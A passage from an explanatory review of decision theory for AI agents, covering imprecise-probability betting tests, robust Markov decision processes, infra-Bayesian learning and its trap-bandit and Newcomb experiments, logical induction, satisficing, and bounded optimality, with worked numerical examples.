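| Dempster's rule, worst-case | 830.7 | 93.6 | 75.7 |

An agent that knew the bias would bet on heads whenever the price was below 0.9, or about 900 times in 1,000. The flat-prior agent came very close to this. Using Dempster's rule instead of conditioning made almost no difference.

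### Eight heads in nine tosses

Peden and colleagues work through a case in which the agents bet on opposite sides. The coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the agents have seen eight heads in nine tosses, and the price of a bet on heads is 0.7. The flat-prior agent has a credence of 9/11, or about 0.818, in heads, so it bets on heads and expects to gain 0.118.

The imprecise agent's set runs from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), so its credence in heads runs from 9/109 to 107/109, or 0.083 to 0.982. Optimist values the two bets as follows:

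$$\text{heads: }\tfrac34(0.982-0.7)+\tfrac14(0.083-0.7)\approx0.057$$

$$\text{tails: }\tfrac34(0.7-0.083)+\tfrac14(0.7-0.982)\approx0.393$$

It bets on tails and loses 0.2 on average, while the flat-prior agent gains 0.2. An agent using the worst-case rule would abstain, because the price lies inside its interval.

Alpha Cut, which drops the distributions that predicted the evidence worst, does not help here. With α at 0.75, the separate cuts for heads and tails raise the lower ends of the two intervals to 0.736 and 0.688. Optimist still bets on tails, because it values that bet at 0.560 and the bet on heads at 0.220. Over the full tests, Peden and colleagues found no significant difference in profit between Alpha Cut and ordinary conditioning.

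They also tried a version of Alpha Cut that keeps only the interval for the side that has come up more often. This agent did as well as the flat prior on the most biased coins. On the others it became overconfident after a few tosses and did worse, most of all when the coin was fair.

### How much depends on the starting set and the task

The poor results for Optimist come from the size of the tallies in its starting set. Its valuations favour heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of its interval. After h heads in n tosses, that midpoint is

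$$\frac12\left(\frac{1+h}{100+n}+\frac{99+h}{100+n}\right)=\frac{50+h}{100+n}$$

This is the same credence as that of a standard Bayesian with the prior Beta(50, 50), who acts as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. That Bayesian would make the same bets as Optimist and earn the same profits. With a set from Beta(1, 2) to Beta(2, 1), Optimist would bet like a Bayesian with the prior Beta(1.5, 1.5) and do almost as well as one with a flat prior.

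Peden and colleagues agree that a narrower set would perform better, but they see a dilemma because it would also represent the agents' initial ignorance less well. Even their wide set leaves out the most extreme possibilities.

The wide set also reduces earnings mainly in the early bets. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that knew the coin's bias was 0.9 would expect to earn 0.41 per bet. On the first bet, expected earnings are 0.38 for the flat-prior agent and 0.26 for Optimist. But over all 1,000 bets, Optimist falls only about 3 points short of the best possible total of 410, and half of that shortfall comes from the first 20 bets. On a fair coin, Optimist should finish about 0.2 points ahead of the flat-prior agent, too little to see on a graph of average profits.

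The worst-case agent also misses most of its early chances to bet, because it abstains whenever the price falls inside its interval. On average, this would happen in more than four of the first five games. These drawbacks matter if the agent has only a few chances to bet, but they quickly matter less in a long series.

The task favours a flat prior. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, no strategy has a higher expected profit than maximizing expected utility with that prior, and the biases of the five coins are spread evenly across that range. The agents also know that the tosses are independent and that the bias never changes. Peden and colleagues acknowledge that other decision problems might give different results.

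The prices are random, so an offer to bet doesn't suggest that the other side knows more about the coin. If someone who knew the coin's bias was 0.9 instead set the price at 0.51 before any tosses, the flat-prior agent would bet on tails and lose 0.39 on average, unless it treated the price as evidence. The worst-case agent would abstain.

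## Learning agents that plan for the worst case

The flat-prior agent did well in those betting tests partly because its hypotheses included each coin's true bias. Guarantees for Bayesian learning agents usually depend on the same condition, called realizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, with a prior probability above zero.

A Bayesian agent's probability for any sequence of observations is the average of the probabilities its hypotheses assign, weighted by their priors. If the true hypothesis has prior w, this average is at least w times the sequence's true probability. For example, if one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true, the agent's probability for everything it has seen is always at least a thousandth of the true probability. This limits the total amount of serious error in its predictions, however long it runs. An agent that acts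 must also explore, because it may learn nothing about actions it never tries.

This protection disappears if the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, with equal prior probability, and the coin is in fact fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 70% are

$$\left(\frac{0.7\times0.3}{0.2\times0.8}\right)^{50}\approx 800{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

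The agent will now pay 65p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. It expects to gain 5p, but it loses 15p on average. Further tosses will make it more certain of the 70% hypothesis, because that is the closer of its two wrong hypotheses to the truth, so it will keep losing money.

A designer could easily add the missing hypothesis here. But *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Any set of hypotheses small enough to compute with is therefore unlikely to include an exact description of the world.

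An agent can instead use less specific hypotheses. "The chance of heads is between 40% and 70%" is true of the fair coin, and it stays true if the bias drifts within that range. An agent that prepares for the worst case within such a hypothesis can have a guarantee without an exact model.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the known probabilities of each next state with a set of possible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return. Research on these models goes back to 1973. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the theory. In its simplest form, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also describes, the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

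$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here P(s,a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state. Value iteration still works, and each step multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The robot that could work or spend a day in repair had a value of 81.7 when sound, given a 20% daily chance of wear. If the chance is instead somewhere between 10% and 40%, the worst case is 40%, because wear always lowers the robot's value. The value of a sound robot then drops to 68.2.

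The robot could also have a slower speed, which earns 9 a day instead of 10 and has a known 20% chance of wear. The robust plan would then be to work slowly, for a guaranteed value of 73.2. If the chance of wear at full speed varied from day to day, a Bayesian agent that considered every value in the range equally likely would plan with the average, 25%. It would work at full speed and expect a value of 78.0.

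### Why the set must factor by state

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the true worst case only if the set of models is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, so that a single model can contain all the worst distributions. Grand-Clément calls such sets rectangular.

Suppose a stall sells umbrellas one day and ice cream the next. It earns 10 on the umbrella day if it rains, 10 on the ice-cream day if it stays dry, and nothing otherwise. The chance of rain, p, is the same on both days and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The stall's expected earnings over the two days are 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, whatever p is. Taking the worst case separately for each day would mean using p = 0.2 for the umbrella day and p = 0.8 for the ice-cream day, which gives a total of 4, a safe but very loose lower bound.

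Working with the shared parameter directly can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard if the set does not factor. In the proof, an agent moves around a network and earns a reward only at its starting node. The probabilities of moving into each node must add up to 1, as must those of moving out of it, so the probabilities at one node constrain those at others. The worst case keeps the agent away from the reward for as long as possible, ideally with a tour that visits every other node once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore settles whether such a tour exists, and that problem is known to be hard.

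A set that factors by state but not by action is still manageable if it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The agent may then need to randomize, as the worst-case bettor did with the two tickets. The best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing from remembering the past.

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a reward while the other never does. The agent does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin every time is worth 2.37, while tossing a coin once and then sticking with whatever worked is worth 4.29. But making the set of models convex adds one in which each action succeeds half the time. Memory does not help in that model, so the best guarantee falls to 2.37. An agent meant to learn needs separate hypotheses and a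 way to update on evidence without losing its worst-case guarantee.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to combine worst-case planning with learning. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the environment stays within the set. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes how an agent can use such hypotheses to merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones. Sets of probabilities cover the lost detail, and the agent still has a guarantee for the full problem.

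Credal sets alone are not enough for updating, because an agent that conditions each distribution separately may abandon its original plan. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore use a more general object, which Aryal and colleagues call an affine measure. It consists of a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the payoff of each history, the agent values a plan at

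$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,E_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

where Ψ is the set of these evaluators. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is the lower expectation across a credal set. When the agent learns E, it updates each evaluator as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(\lambda\mu\,1_E,\;\;b+\lambda\,E_\mu[f\,1_{\text{not-}E}]\big)$$

The factor 1_E keeps only the histories in which E is true. The offset stores the value that the agent's plan would have had in the other histories. The agent then rescales the set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. This rescaling does not change its ranking of plans.

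Suppose an agent has 40p and is shown the painted coin, which has whichever of "X" and "not-X" is true on its heads side. After seeing the coin, the agent can exchange its 40p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Its best plan is to buy the ticket whichever side shows, since that yields 50p on average whether or not X is true. But if the agent conditions each distribution separately and follows the worst-case rule, it will keep its 40p after seeing either side, because of dilation.

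An infra-Bayesian agent needs only two evaluators here, one for X being true and one for X being false. Each has a scale of 1/2 after the update, because "X" had a 50% chance of showing. If X is true, "not-X" would have shown only on tails, where the ticket pays nothing, so the offset is 0. If X is false, "not-X" would have shown only on heads, where the ticket pays £1, so the offset is half of that, 50p. Before rescaling, the agent's choices have these values:

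| Choice after "X" shows | X is true | X is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | ½ × 100 + 0 = 50p | ½ × 0 + 50 = 50p | 50p |
| Keep the 40p | ½ × 40 + 0 = 20p | ½ × 40 + 50 = 70p | 20p |

The agent buys the ticket, as it planned. It also has no reason to pay to avoid free information, because it can always plan to ignore what it sees and will stick to that plan.

With a single evaluator, the rule reduces to conditioning. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 0 at the start. After learning E, the agent values each remaining plan at E_μ[f 1_E] plus an offset. The offset is the same for every choice still open, so rescaling removes it and divides the rest by μ(E):

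$$\frac{E_\mu[f\,1_E]}{\mu(E)}=E_\mu[f\mid E]$$

This is the expected payoff under Bayes' rule. The offset matters only when the set contains evaluators that disagree about it.

A philosophical drawback of this update is that an infra-Bayesian, unlike an ordinary Bayesian, cannot revise its beliefs without considering what it values. Its offsets depend on its payoffs and on what it would have done if the evidence had been different. Its behaviour is a form of resolute choice, so critics who see no reason to stick to an earlier plan will not accept this update either.

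### What the agent can learn

Regret normally compares an agent's reward with that of the best policy for the true environment. A hypothesis that only limits what can happen doesn't single out one environment, so Kosoy and Appel use a lower benchmark, the reward that someone could guarantee knowing only that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the agent's hypotheses include "at least 30%" and "at least 60%". Both are true, and the more informative one sets the benchmark. An agent with low regret does about as well as someone who knows only that the chance of heads is at least 60%. That may be less reward than someone who knew the true chance could get.

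*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies this kind of learning in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Each arm has a credal set that the agent doesn't know. In every round, an imaginary opponent can pick any distribution from that set, based on everything that has happened so far. Kosoy's 2024 thesis on the same problem gives the example of a city that sets its traffic light timing each day. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but residents switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights.

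Kosoy's algorithm tracks which hypotheses still fit the results. It picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, then plays the best arm under that hypothesis until it has enough data to narrow the set of hypotheses. If the chosen hypothesis is true, the agent earns at least that worst-case reward on average. If the agent earns less, the results help rule the hypothesis out.

If a limited number of parameters can describe the hypotheses, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A run 100 times as long has about ten times the total regret, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Regret grows only logarithmically if there is a clear gap between what competing hypotheses predict for the arms that matter.

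*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems and largely characterizes which ones an agent can learn. Its algorithm makes predictions through an artificial market. The design is partly inspired by logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside the set it allows. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's reward. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can win more than that total, the market cannot contradict a true hypothesis or overestimate rewards for long.

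Appel and Kosoy apply this to robust Markov decision processes that the agent faces over many episodes. Their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, while the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000, though both bounds also depend on the number of states, actions and steps. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its regret bound.

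### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Their program stores only the corner points of each set, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. When they gave the agent a single evaluator, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

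They then tested it on a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it gets 0.3 less per step than it could have, when arm 2 averages 0.4 and arm 1 would have averaged 0.7. A Bayesian agent that always pulls arm 1 could fall short by as much as 0.5, when arm 1 averages 0.3 and arm 2 would have averaged 0.8.

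However, the Bayesians in this comparison had point priors, so each was certain of one particular pair of probabilities. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it would also choose arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore shows the danger of unfounded certainty rather than a general advantage over Bayesian agents.

The trap bandit is more informative because the agents can learn from experience. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often, but planned for the worst case on whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesians in the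 table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

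With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent did far worse than the infra-Bayesian agent. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, barely helped, and 64.5% of runs still had a catastrophe. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and did much better in mostly safe ones.

Each agent's behavior can be inferred from the figures, which imply that a run lasted 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. That arm's average reward was therefore 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. The misinformed Bayesian kept pulling it until the first catastrophe, which proved that the world was risky. In a typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. An agent that chose at random would have had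 about half as much regret.

A Bayesian can avoid the trap without a very accurate prior. Once it knows which arm pays more often, it will avoid that arm if its credence in a risky world is above 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian that started with even odds would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up a similar amount of reward in safe worlds. Worst-case planning kept the agent from giving the risky world too little weight, but a less confident prior would also have done this.

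### Newcomb's problem

Some environments respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, drivers may adapt to a self-driving car's known habits. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard extreme case. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

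In the version by Aryal and colleagues, the small prize is $1 and the large one is $10. If the predictor is right with probability α, the two policies have these expected payoffs:

$$\text{one box: }10\alpha\qquad\qquad\text{two boxes: }\alpha\times 1+(1-\alpha)\times 11=11-10\alpha$$

Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent took one box above that accuracy and two boxes below it. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box when the predictor is accurate enough, because it treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, because it counts only an action's effects, and the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

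This test provides little evidence about learning or pessimism. The program gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn and no unknown worst case to plan for. It succeeded because it compared policies and took into account how the prediction depends on them. Any agent that did the same with ordinary probabilities would get the same result.

Kosoy and Appel's original treatment of perfect predictors relies more heavily on the worst case. They include one environment for each possible prediction and give the agent an enormous reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is therefore always the environment with the correct prediction, which pays $10 if the agent takes one box and $1 if it takes both, so the agent takes one. Gelb's introduction covers agents that face such problems repeatedly, and gives a condition under which the best policy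 for a problem encoded this way is also best for the original problem.

### Choosing the set

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the set contains the truth. If the robot's designers had allowed for at most a 40% chance of wear at full speed but the true chance were 60%, working at full speed would be worth 57.9, less than the guaranteed minimum of 68.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its designers had included risky worlds in its set. Without them, it would have pulled the trapped arm and could not have found the right explanation even after a catastrophe. The misinformed Bayesian could learn from its first disaster because it gave risky worlds a 1% chance.

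An agent can sometimes use data to choose the set of transition probabilities it plans against. Grand-Clément shows that if a statistical method produces sets that contain the true probabilities 95% of the time, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value at least 95% of the time. But this result assumes that the observations come from one fixed process, which a Bayesian with a reasonable prior can usually learn too. The result is less useful when the agent faces unpredictable people or dangers that nobody has observed.

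Making the set very wide does not solve the problem. If anything can happen after any action, every action has the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing. Infra-Bayesians reply that an agent can give weights to its hypotheses. Suppose it gives a 95% weight to an ordinary model of the world and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen. The second hypothesis lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the agent can ignore it and act on the first. If the agent combined the two hypotheses without weights, the worst case would always come from the second, and the ordinary model would make no difference.

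Kosoy and Appel's approach reduces what designers need to know. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot uses ordinary probabilities for objects and sets of probabilities for the people around it. The designers only have to set bounds on what people might do, which is easier than predicting what they will do. But the designers still have to decide which uncertainties to weight by probability and which to handle by planning for the worst case, and the theory doesn't specify how. In the trap bandit, for example, the infra-Bayesian agent would have behaved exactly like the misinformed Bayesian if its designers had given risky worlds a weight of 1% instead of preparing for the worst.

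## Rationality for agents with limited computing power

The standard theory requires more computation than any machine can do. The agent must know every logical consequence of its beliefs, and it must calculate the expected utility of every option before the situation changes. For example, a traveller deciding when to leave for the airport must finish the calculation in time to catch the flight.

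The probability axioms require logical knowledge because, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible state, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent's credence must be 0. A credence of 10% seems sensible to anyone who has not calculated the digit, but it breaks the axioms either way. Philosophers call an agent that meets this requirement logically omniscient.

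No program can fully meet the standard Bayesian requirement to be certain of every logical truth, however long it runs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. If every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, no arithmetical formula can define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. A weaker version requires probability 1 only for statements that follow from the usual axioms. Formulas can define some probability assignments that meet this version, but no program can compute one. Such a program would separate all provable statements from all disprovable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

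Choosing an action is hard too. Exact inference is intractable in general, and approximation does not help an agent that needs a guarantee after every signal it might receive. Liu proves that, under a standard complexity assumption, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee such an agent a larger share of the best available payoff than it could secure by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action.

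### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace logical omniscience with a weaker version of the sure-loss requirement. Their agent may hold credences that lose money, as long as no fast betting program can exploit them without limit. The definition imagines a market that opens once a day:

- On day n, the agent sets a price from $0 to $1 for a ticket on each mathematical statement. The ticket pays $1 if the statement is true.
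- A separate process publishes more theorems each day, such as all those with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its running time can grow only as a polynomial in n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not, counting every combination of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

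A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no such trader can exploit. Suppose an agent always prices a ticket that pays $1 if "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so this agent is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

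In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey the probability axioms. Each price converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs of them. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests using such credences when two programs can read each other's code and one must act before it can prove what the other will do.

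Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can generate these prices. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, with a budget for each and less weight on those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth values. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. Suitable prices always exist because the definition requires traders' purchases and sales to change gradually as prices change. Without that restriction, no price would be suitable for the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents", because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

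Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is far too slow to use because it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the statements on sale. With 20 statements, there are over a million combinations. No program can calculate how long a provable statement's price will take to get close to $1, since that would reveal which statements are provable. An agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing by a particular date. The algorithm also cannot devote extra computation to the question that a decision depends on.

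### Satisficing

In 1955 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time take the first option that meets an aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes this rule, now known as satisficing.

Suppose the flats in a city have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each viewing deducts 2 points. Someone with an aspiration level of 80 views five flats on average and takes one worth 90 on average, for a net gain of 80. Someone who views 50 flats and takes the best gets one worth about 98 but loses 100 points to viewings.

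The net gain depends on the level. At 95, the search takes 20 viewings on average and the net gain falls to 57.5. The best level is 80, because another viewing would improve on a flat worth 80 by 2 points on average, which equals the 2 points that each viewing subtracts from the gain. Calculating the best level requires knowing how the values are distributed, so a searcher who satisfices well has either done some calculation or been lucky.

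In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) thinks Simon's approach suits AI agents built on large pretrained models. These agents often discover what their tools do while they work, so they cannot compute an optimal policy in advance. Foster suggests judging their decisions relative to the information, time and resources they had. This standard is fairer than comparing them with a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't specify how good a decision has to be.

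### When simple rules predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be more accurate than fuller calculations and also take less computation. One of his examples is Take The Best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two German cities has more people. An agent using the rule checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city is a capital or has a top-division football club. It bases its answer on the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

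In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested Take The Best on 20 data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression, which gives every clue a weight, used 7.7 clues on average, and Take The Best used 2.4. Regression was right 77% of the time on the data used for fitting, compared with 75% for Take The Best. On the new data, Take The Best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. When there are few examples to learn from, some of regression's weights reflect chance patterns in the sample.

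This result is stronger evidence against one method of calculation than against expected utility. A Bayesian whose prior gave high probability to a few clues mattering most would also resist accidental patterns. Das argues that a simple rule that performs better must either produce better inferences or contain useful information about its setting, and that a designer who has this information should use it. Gigerenzer calls rules that exploit the structure of their surroundings "ecologically rational". Das objects that the term provides no way to tell which of two rules is better, or what to do when an agent has many different tasks.

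### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, look for a more exact standard. They compare four:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.
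- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of computation and action, allowing for the cost of thinking.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the best program for its machine and its environment.

An agent with metalevel rationality takes account of delay, but choosing the best computation is itself a computation, often harder than the original decision. If the agent also accounts for the time that choice takes, it has to reason about how to reason about its reasoning, and so on without end.

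### From the best action to the best program

The formal definition of bounded optimality starts with a machine M and the set L_M of programs it can run. Running program l in environment E produces a history of events, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. If the possible environments have probabilities p(E), the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

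Perfect rationality takes the same maximum over every possible way of turning observations into actions, including ways no program on M could carry out in time. Bounded optimality considers only programs that M can run, so some program always meets the standard.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory can hold any one of 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. That program will sometimes miss the best move, but it will take the time limit into account, whereas a program that searches every line of play to the end will lose on time.

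Choosing programs instead of actions can also change the solution to a problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If perfect reasoners play a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

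A program can also be the best overall without being the best at any one task. Das points out that an agent with many tasks may do better overall by using crude methods for some of them, because better methods would take resources it needs for the others.

### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for a machine that runs ready-made decision procedures one after another. Each procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends. At the deadline, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has finished. In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds.

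If the machine runs all three in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the last is always too late. The machine has an answer worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and an answer worth 0.5 if it falls later.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure alone | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure alone | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
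| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No other sequence is worth more than 0.25. A machine that chose the procedure with the highest-quality answer would get only 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure first adds nothing, because the value of its early answer exactly offsets the loss from delaying the 5-second procedure. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it first would raise the total to 0.30, which is more than any procedure could achieve alone.

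An early answer is useful only if the deadline is uncertain. For a known deadline, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds available, the best program is the 5-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces utility by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is its quality and t is its run time.

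They also simulate a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. It can use 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network that takes t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). If each second of computation reduced utility by 0.05, the 3-second network would be best, with 93% accuracy. If each second reduced it by 0.2, the 2-second network would be best, with 83% accuracy. When letters arrived at random, the best single network and the best sequence of networks both did best at six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

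### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A slightly faster chip can change which program is best, so results about strict bounded optimality may apply to only one machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. Let V\*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

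$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ge V^*(l',M,n)\quad\text{for every program }l'\text{ and every }n>n_0$$

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, so the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival in the worst case.

Under this standard, a designer can build one program for any deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If the true deadline is t seconds, the first deadline in this series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast would therefore finish them within t seconds.

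With the three procedures above, the faster machine would have an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. This program is worth 0.55 for the 10-second uniform deadline. The best program for that machine and deadline is worth 0.58, so not knowing the deadline lowers the value by only about 0.03. The standard's weakness is that k can be any constant, so a program that needed a machine a million times as fast would still qualify.

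### The designer's problem

Under bounded optimality, someone still has to find the best program, which for the chess computer would mean comparing an astronomical number of programs against every opponent they might meet. Das accepts that this search is usually intractable, and that bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

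Das replies that the designer has to solve the problem only once, while a perfectly rational agent must solve one for every decision. A year of computing is too much for sorting one letter but may be reasonable for a program that will sort a billion. But this helps little if the work grows exponentially. If each yes-or-no choice in the design doubles the work, a billion times as much computing allows for only about 30 more choices.

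Designers can make the problem manageable by considering fewer programs. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian prove that some best sequence runs its networks in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks to choose from, that leaves about a trillion sequences, and their algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps. Small errors also do little harm. If each procedure's quality is within 0.01 of the best available for its run time, and the designer estimates that quality to within 0.01, the finished program falls at most 0.03 short of the best. But this guarantee covers only programs that run such procedures in sequence, and a different design might do much better.

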